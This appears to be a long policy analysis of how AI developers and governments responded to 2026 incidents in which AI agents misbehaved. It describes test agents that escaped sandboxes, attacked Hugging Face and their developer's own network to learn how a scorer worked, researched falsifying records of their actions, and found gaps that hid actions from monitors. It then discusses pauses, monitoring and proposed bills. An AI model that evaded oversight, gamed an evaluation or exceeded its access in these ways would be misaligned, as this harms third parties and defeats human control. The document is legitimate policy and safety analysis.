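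The penalties do not distinguish between reversible and irreversible catastrophes either. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so for them even the larger fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. In the EU, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

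European rules also take some account of whether harm can be reversed. The code of practice that helps companies comply with the AI Act lists loss of control as one of four risks they must always assess, and difficulty of reversal as one of the features that can make a risk systemic. Companies still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so it is unclear how much these provisions change what they do.

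### Real duties or mostly disclosure

The prospect of an AI catastrophe led companies and governments to act even though none had happened by July 2026. By then, a dozen companies had written safety frameworks, at least one had added expensive safeguards against biological weapons, and three American states and the EU had turned parts of these frameworks into law. Illinois requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids them to make false statements about their compliance. From August 2026, the European Commission could also order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the market. These are legal duties, so a company can no longer abandon them just because a rival has.

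However, a developer subject to the Illinois law can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions between version 3.0 and 8 July. These may not have weakened the policy, but they show how easily a company can change such a document. Of the other provisions that would have made a developer stop, Newsom vetoed the one in SB 1047, New York removed the one in the RAISE Act, and Anthropic withdrew its own. The main one remaining is the European power to withdraw a model, which would be little help once people had copied the weights.

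*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this kind of light regulation "extremely unsafe" and argues that governments should build the ability to halt AI development before they agree whether to use it. The institute is a non-profit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause extinction, and the paper's assessment depends on a high estimate of the danger. Someone with a lower estimate could see the same laws as a sensible first step, since disclosure gives regulators information they would need for anything stricter.

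It is also hard to tell which kind of catastrophe people expected. A threshold of 50 deaths suggests that legislators were at least as worried about recoverable disasters as about extinction. Companies had other reasons to write frameworks, including their reputations and the prospect of stricter laws, and the biologists at Asilomar had similar motives. There is therefore much stronger evidence that people acted because they expected an AI catastrophe than that they acted because it might be irreversible.

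The prospect of an irreversible catastrophe seems to have affected the direction of AI development more than its pace. Companies added safeguards and published more about their models, but no law or promise before July 2026 is known to have made a frontier developer stop training for long. This is roughly what one would expect if companies and governments accept precautions that barely set them back but avoid those that might make them fall behind competitors.

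Anthropic's retreat could also affect future laws. Karnofsky has observed that, in the current political climate, regulators can much more easily require what developers already do than what no developer does. If so, company practice roughly limits what a legislature will demand. Pausing was no longer part of that practice at Anthropic, the first company to promise it.

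## What AI companies changed after the incidents of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. That summer, OpenAI paused some of its training after its AI agents attacked another company, and it paused again in September. The incidents behind these decisions did far less damage than a catastrophe would, and most of it was repairable. They are the best evidence so far of how frontier developers respond to a recoverable failure of their own technology. But this evidence covers only a few months and mostly two companies, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

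### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these tests lacked some of the safeguards in its public products, and that an unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and intended it to work alone. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, where they looked for ways to cheat.

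METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which it does not name.

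The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks early on, but they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task and refused to join, and a few tried to obstruct it. Another stopped because the attack was outside its task, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO".

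Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and made the connection public on 21 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. A small part of the harm may be permanent, because some agents copied private test data into a public dataset, where other people may have downloaded it.

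The most worrying part came after the attack on Hugging Face, when agents broke into OpenAI's own network between 13 and 19 July and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a large group of linked computers. OpenAI's staff acted within Gruetzemacher's short window, while the agents still ran on machines that people could identify, but not until eight days after the attack had begun.

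OpenAI could have acted much sooner. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, so they repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Dillon and Tinsley's work on near misses would predict this, but poor communication between teams would explain it just as well.

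OpenAI also already had software that could have helped. It reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, and looks for dangerous plans. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had not applied such monitoring to these tests and, like the makers of CT scanners, began using the safeguard it had only because of an accident.

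### Other incidents

Hugging Face was one of several victims. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. In June, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The authorities learned of this only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had used access keys they found online to obtain data from the US Census Bureau.

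In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute found while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it had taken two unsanctioned actions outside the simulated network. According to OpenAI's account of outside evaluations, the institute thought unclear instructions might have contributed, because nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet.

By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI began a broad review of its models' past activity only after July, and such a review will find incidents that would otherwise have been missed, so the number does not show that incidents were becoming more common. Similarly, a developer that has disclosed no incidents may have searched less carefully.

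An incident on 20 September led to the second pause. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run was trying to identify the writer of a blog post. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet, but when its searches failed, it found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. There was no sign of serious harm.

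The failure was still alarming because it came a month after OpenAI announced tighter controls. A monitoring system sent an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The response took about five times that long, though it is unclear whether this alert was in that category.

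### Pauses, a shelved model and outside evaluators

Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

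On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His first proposed step was to put independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the call to slow down. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said instead that laboratories that can't control their systems should shut down. Altman's support for Amodei helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so a joint slowdown could bring legal trouble even if its purpose were safety.

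The September pause was wider than the August one. OpenAI stopped the run in which the agent had escaped, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to do this while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, without live internet access.

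OpenAI calls this an 11-day pause, which puts its start on the day of the incident. But its report says it decided on the wider pause "subsequently", so some of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new training run with more alignment training, which teaches models to behave as their developers intend.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 28 September 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which made unauthorised behaviour a greater concern.

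Anthropic made its most visible change on 15 October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now had access to the company similar to an employee's. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, says Anthropic suspended some tests that gave models internet access. The company also delayed a stage of pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data.

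| Date in 2026 | Company | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI | Stops frontier models running code or using online tools in research clusters | Restores access in stages |
| August | OpenAI | Pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | Frontier training is under way again by 20 September |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Amodei calls for a slower pace | Altman backs him |
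| 20 September | OpenAI | Stops one run, then pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | Resumes on 1 October without live internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Confirms that it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Announces METR's employee-like access | METR is to publish its findings |
| Reported in November | Anthropic | Suspends some tests with internet access and delays a stage of pre-training | No general halt |
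| 18 November | OpenAI | Publishes its safeguards from training to release | No general halt |

### What carried on

OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, from its policy newsletter, says the August measures were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". In early September, the company announced that it had met its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do several days' worth of a skilled researcher's work under human direction. It was still aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Automating research may affect the pace of development more than any single release, because it could speed up all of a company's other work.

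The companies also kept competing commercially. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in mid-November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had postponed its public listing to the following year, while Anthropic's was days away. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users another new model.

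Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures, so customers worried about agents escaping had little reason to prefer one company to the other. Waymo, by contrast, had not had a similar failure when Cruise lost its permits. Amodei's essay and Altman's reply suggest that the two AI companies saw a reason to cooperate, as the nuclear utilities had, but they kept competing for the same customers.

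AI companies' unreleased models kept improving. Employees told Axios that by late November these models were better than every released system at mathematics, science and AI research, but had become harder to control in internal tests. A mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, that he had produced with help from a research version of Anthropic's Claude. Exame reports that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified the proof.

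### More effect on direction than on pace

The two OpenAI pauses add up to 25 days, or less than 7% of a year. The delay to its next model may have been shorter, because neither pause stopped all research. If half of the work towards that model could continue, the pauses would have delayed it by about 12 days. The hold on the largest planned run could have caused a longer delay. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when its next models would otherwise have been ready, so outsiders can only guess at the total delay.

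OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after announcing that it was holding back GPT-6.1, so customers waited about seven weeks and then got a later version. Bloomberg reported that the new model produces documents that follow users' instructions more closely and handles difficult tasks more efficiently. These improvements are welcome, but they do not show whether the model also stays within its authority, which was the main problem with GPT-6.1.

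OpenAI's work changed direction more clearly. The company moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. These changes address specific causes of the July breach. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards from research through internal use to public release.

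One of these safeguards addresses the September failure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November document, describes a system called Control Room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build a shutdown mechanism for every experiment. Staff would still have to decide to use it, and a faster switch would not have resolved their confusion in September about whether to stop the run.

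The monitoring may end up being a bigger burden than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. Over a year, that equals 73 days of running the monitored models, while the pauses totaled 25 days. The comparison is crude because OpenAI has not said how much of its computing the monitoring covers, and a paused company can use its computers for other things. Even so, a permanent increase of this size is a more serious commitment than a short pause that makes the news.

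| Change | Main cost | Still in force in late November? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Delayed research | No | METR's investigation did not cover it |
| Wider monitoring at OpenAI | About 20% more computing for the models it covers | Yes | METR and Redwood found gaps in a pilot review but had not verified the fixes |
| No live internet in frontier training at OpenAI | Limits on research | Yes | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
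| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | Seven weeks without an update | Replaced by GPT-6.2 | The delay was public, but the test results behind it were not |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Staff time and access to confidential information | Yes | METR can publish without Anthropic's approval |

Changes that stopped work ended within weeks, and most of the changes that lasted allowed development to continue. A short pause is not a failure if the company has fixed the problem, but OpenAI had not fully fixed its problem in August. It had spent weeks strengthening its research systems, and an agent still escaped on 20 September. The agents that tested its defences after that escape found more weaknesses, so it is hard to be confident that none remained on 1 October.

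Most of the new safeguards also rely on methods that were already nearly ready, and none is a new architecture of the kind Gans wants governments to fund. OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models. If that works, security could improve as fast as the models do, and the company would have another reason to build more capable ones.

These safeguards should help against both recoverable and irreversible harm, because a model that cannot leave its developer's computers cannot hide copies of itself elsewhere. They help much less if the monitors can be fooled. METR found that agents in the July attack had researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records it assessed contained at least one small falsification. Monitoring that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that there was no clumsy misbehaviour,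 but weaker evidence that there was no well-hidden misbehaviour.

### What outsiders could verify

METR's investigation of the July breach was unusually open for the industry. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said the report noted any removal that was important to its conclusions.

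Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI limited the investigation's scope, asking METR and Redwood to examine only a short period in July. METR did not study the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network, or the company's plans to prevent similar incidents. The break-in was probably the event most relevant to a permanent loss of control, but for information about it the public depends on OpenAI and advisers it chose, including the security company CrowdStrike.

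METR also acknowledged a conflict that would affect any inspector that relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. It needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation after imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

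METR has since asked for more than it got in July. It wants investigators to trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and to judge whether the developer's remedy would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. OpenAI resumed training 11 days after the September incident, so an inquiry that long would have either delayed the restart or finished after it.

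A separate review shows why outside checks are useful. On 22 October, METR and Redwood disclosed several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI's own staff might have found the same problem, but they had reason to want training to resume.

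Anthropic's arrangement goes further than the July investigation. METR's six researchers have desks, company laptops and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. They cannot see customers' data, confidential legal advice or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can remove material only in narrow categories it set in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

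Not every evaluator has this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators at the lowest of three access levels, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised a similar approach to embedded evaluators. Anthropic was also in early discussions about evaluation with Hugging Face, which had just experienced an incident involving escaped agents.

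Anthropic compares METR's researchers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement, since banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedures. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both reactions are reasonable. Six people can find a serious problem that the company has missed or played down, but they cannot show that no such problem exists. Unlike bank examiners, they have no legal power to make the company fix what they find.

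### Why the companies responded

One explanation is that the companies learned from what went wrong. OpenAI's new training supports this because it closely matched the causes of the July breach. OpenAI also abandoned the model that escaped in September, even though that model had done little harm and the existing training signal had already penalised the behaviour. A company that cared only about appearances could have patched the gap and kept the same model.

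OpenAI missed an opportunity to learn in May and made major changes only after a widely reported breach that had an outside victim. The first signs in May led to no pause, while a nearly harmless escape in September led to the widest one. This may be because OpenAI's leaders knew by September how badly such behaviour could end, but it could equally be because journalists and senators were watching them.

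The August pause may have had a second cause. Early that month, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. The company said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The breach and the Astra finding came too close together to tell how much either would have changed alone.

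Employees probably influenced the companies too. AP reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 because its own researchers had raised security concerns. In November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic about keeping future models internal or halting the training of more advanced ones. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for limiting the advance of the most powerful systems until people can reliably control them. Neither company has committed to such a limit. Employees can therefore delay a model they think is not ready, but there is less evidence that they can stop the race to build more powerful ones.

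Concern for reputation could make the companies more cautious or less. Both want businesses to trust agents with important work, and an agent that exceeds its authority is a defective product as well as a safety risk, so OpenAI might have delayed GPT-6.1 even if nobody had mentioned catastrophe. Investors also have reason to dislike scandals before a public listing. But they also want growth, which may help explain why a company would prefer an 11-day pause to a six-month one.

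There is less direct evidence about liability. OpenAI's two main posts from August do not mention it, but a company facing possible claims would have little reason to discuss them in public. Its lawyers very probably considered the possibility, because its agents had entered other organisations' computers without permission. Fear of claims would give a developer a strong reason to keep its agents off other people's systems, as OpenAI's ban on live internet access during frontier training does. That fear would give the developer much less reason to prevent a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for the damage.

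The companies also had reason to expect regulation. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, and the Senate was already investigating the July breach. Anthropic linked its new evaluators to both the voluntary White House accord it had signed and Amodei's essay. Like the biologists before Asilomar, AI developers may hope that setting their own limits will make stricter rules seem unnecessary. The timing fits this explanation, but the summer's incidents would have pressured the companies at the same time even without the threat of regulation.

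A better test would be an incident that outsiders had not yet heard about. If a company paused a valuable training run because of one, when no one outside the company was demanding it, learning would be a much more convincing explanation. METR's team at Anthropic is well placed to see such a decision and can publish what it finds.

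## What governments did after the incidents of 2026

Governments responded to the summer's incidents more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic did. By 4 December 2026, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from developers. Members of Congress had held hearings and drafted several bills, but Congress had not passed any of them. Some of this work began before anyone outside the two companies knew of the attack, so it is hard to tell how much effect the attack had.

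### Voluntary measures came first

President Trump signed an executive order in early June that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His administration was already dealing with developers when the news broke. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the administration's other steps in July. By 1 July it was in advanced talks with developers about voluntary safety standards. On 14 July it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security problems that AI discovers. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that it was considering a new watchdog to vet frontier models, similar to the body that supervises American stockbrokers.

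In late September, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Tam counts among the voluntary, industry-led safeguards that the administration prefers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If this deadline rests only on the accord, a developer could miss it without breaking the law.

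The accord's main advantage was speed. Companies signed it about ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, whereas Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement as easily as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. An auditor may also hesitate to criticise the developer that chooses and pays it.

The administration has some legal power over individual models. It put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them shortly before the breach. In August, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, but the AI Act had set that date long before.

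### A kill switch that might not have applied

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability if a system could cause catastrophic harm.

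The bill would require the department to write detailed rules within 90 days and companies to report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A single day's fine for defying an order could be nearly seven times the largest fine under the Illinois law.

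Lieu and Moran's bill might not have covered the breach that drew attention to it. The table compares the bill's conditions, as Broadband Breakfast describes them, with what happened in July.

| Condition in the bill | The July breach |
|---|---|
| Training the system cost over $100 million in computing | Likely for a frontier model |
| The operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | The research model responsible for most of the attack had no customers |
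| The incident occurs outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" | The attack began during a cybersecurity test |

Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* concludes that the breach would probably not have triggered the bill's emergency power. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's test and the attack on them arguably took place outside it. OpenAI was also testing models other than the research model, and one of those might have earned enough money to qualify. Broadband Breakfast leaves the question open, and a court might have to settle it.

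The bill as worded could miss both of the incidents that led OpenAI to pause. In the second, on 20 September, an agent escaped during a training run. A training run may not count as structured testing, but a model still in training has no customers.

Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, are supposed to provoke dangerous behaviour. A company might do less testing if it had to report each success as an emergency, which is a good reason to treat tests differently. Congress could avoid this by exempting tests from reporting only when their effects stay on the developer's own computers. The law would also need to cover models used internally, since developers often run new models for months before selling them.

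On the same day, two other representatives introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which bases its coverage on training instead of sales. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one. The bill could therefore cover an unreleased prototype.

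The Kill Switch Act probably fits the breach badly because Lieu's office drafted it before the breach was disclosed. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach and eight days before OpenAI took responsibility. Lieu and Moran had a solution ready when a suitable problem appeared, much as Kingdon would have predicted, and then had only two days to adapt it.

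The reporting deadline might not have made much difference in July either. OpenAI announced the breach the day after it traced the attack, far sooner than the 15 days the bill allows. Illinois gives developers 72 hours. The response was delayed because OpenAI's staff did not notice the attack for about a week, and a reporting deadline does little to speed up detection.

### Who should pay for what an agent does

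On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The subcommittee's chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, asked why the law should not make developers pay for the damage their systems cause. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Sam Altman of OpenAI declined an invitation to testify.

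Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that victims might already be able to sue for negligence, a defective product or deceptive business practices. But he expected years of confusing court decisions, because nobody wrote these laws for autonomous systems. Criminal laws usually require proof that a person intended the harm, a requirement that is hard to apply when no person chose the target.

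Ohm recommended strict liability when an AI agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. His rule might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because it injured nobody and a website that hosts AI models may not count as critical infrastructure. Hawley's broader version would have covered the breach, but he raised it as a question, not as a finished bill.

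The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group did not ask for money. It sought a court order barring OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". A judge could impose such an order long before Congress agreed on a statute, but the order would bind only OpenAI.

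Senators also heard about a person who had used AI to attack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos said an AI system had directed the attacker towards the utility's controls and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Many small American utilities lack the staff to monitor their networks, so the next target might be less well prepared.

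Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told a Senate subcommittee, "These are our warning shots." Senator Andy Kim, its senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many other such incidents. Australia's authorities could not respond to the June incident on their health statistics portal until September, when they first heard of it.

Legislators soon proposed holding developers liable. In October, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft from December, also included liability.

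House Republicans introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, one of four bills described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. It would set up a national board to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI, and recommend ways to prevent more. The board could not make rules, and nobody would face liability because of its findings. Companies might speak more openly to such a board than to a prosecutor or a court. But the board would have no enforcement powers, so it would have to rely on others to act on its recommendations.

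### What the November election can and cannot show

On 3 November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres heavily influenced their vote.

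Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor". Because the question combined the two, the figure doesn't show how many of these voters were worried about dangerous AI. The total would be 56% if 40% of all voters cared only about data centres, 10% only about AI safety, and 6% about both. It would also be 56% if the first two numbers were swapped, but the share worried about safety would rise from 16% to 46%.

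Even if the poll had asked about AI alone, voters could have called it a major factor because they worried about their jobs, their children's use of chatbots or extinction. The poll also has no comparison from before the breach, so it cannot show whether the summer's incidents made anyone more worried.

Voters approved more than 40 local restrictions on data centres through ballot measures. People can object to data centres because they use a lot of electricity and water, without fearing a loss of control of AI. But the AI Policy Institute's June poll suggests that the two concerns overlap, because fewer people wanted a local ban when the alternative was a data centre with safety and other requirements.

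In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voters' backlash. To test that guess, a pollster would have to ask people separately whether safety, jobs and data centres had changed their votes.

The election may affect AI policy regardless of what voters wanted. House Democrats chose Lieu, the main sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, as chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their leadership, so he will help set the agenda from January. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to quickly investigate the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. Politicians may also believe they have a mandate to regulate AI, even though the exit poll does not show what kind of regulation voters wanted.

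Politicians agree on the need to act but have argued over who should do it. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one because they wanted to keep AI within their own committees. States may move faster. Democrats won six more governorships and took full control of six more state governments.

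### Four bills compared

By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI besides the Kill Switch Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, whose text Targeted News Service dates to 2 December.

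Hashim and his co-authors at the newsletter Transformer find that these three proposals are similar in structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced AI, and would also let the government block a dangerous model.

| Bill | Who would test models | How the government could stop one | Models not yet released |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Mainly concerns shutdown, not testing | Homeland Security orders a slowdown or shutdown | Probably not covered |
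| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | It can block a dangerous model | July version covered them once training began |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | It can refuse a licence | Need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary can block release | Tested even before internal use |

The MONITOR Act would require a licence, so a model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay safe models along with dangerous ones. If the regulator can only veto models, understaffing could let a dangerous one through. That risk matters most when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

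The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on testing. It would require companies' models to meet government safety standards, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company uses a model internally, a rule that would probably have applied to the research model behind most of the July attack. However, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so evaluators would need to contain a model properly before testing its capabilities.

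The act's liability rules fit the breach more closely. They would make developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The Kill Switch Act instead relies on fines, which would go to the government, not the victim.

None of the three newer proposals would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls her bill "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If the bill passed, Illinois could keep its yearly audits, and another state could demand more. Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards.

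The bill's most unusual provisions would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how many resources they put into developing them. It could also require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim argues that these powers would, in practice, let the office ban fully automated AI research. This part of the bill addresses an anticipated risk, since no incident in 2026 resulted from AI systems designing their own successors.

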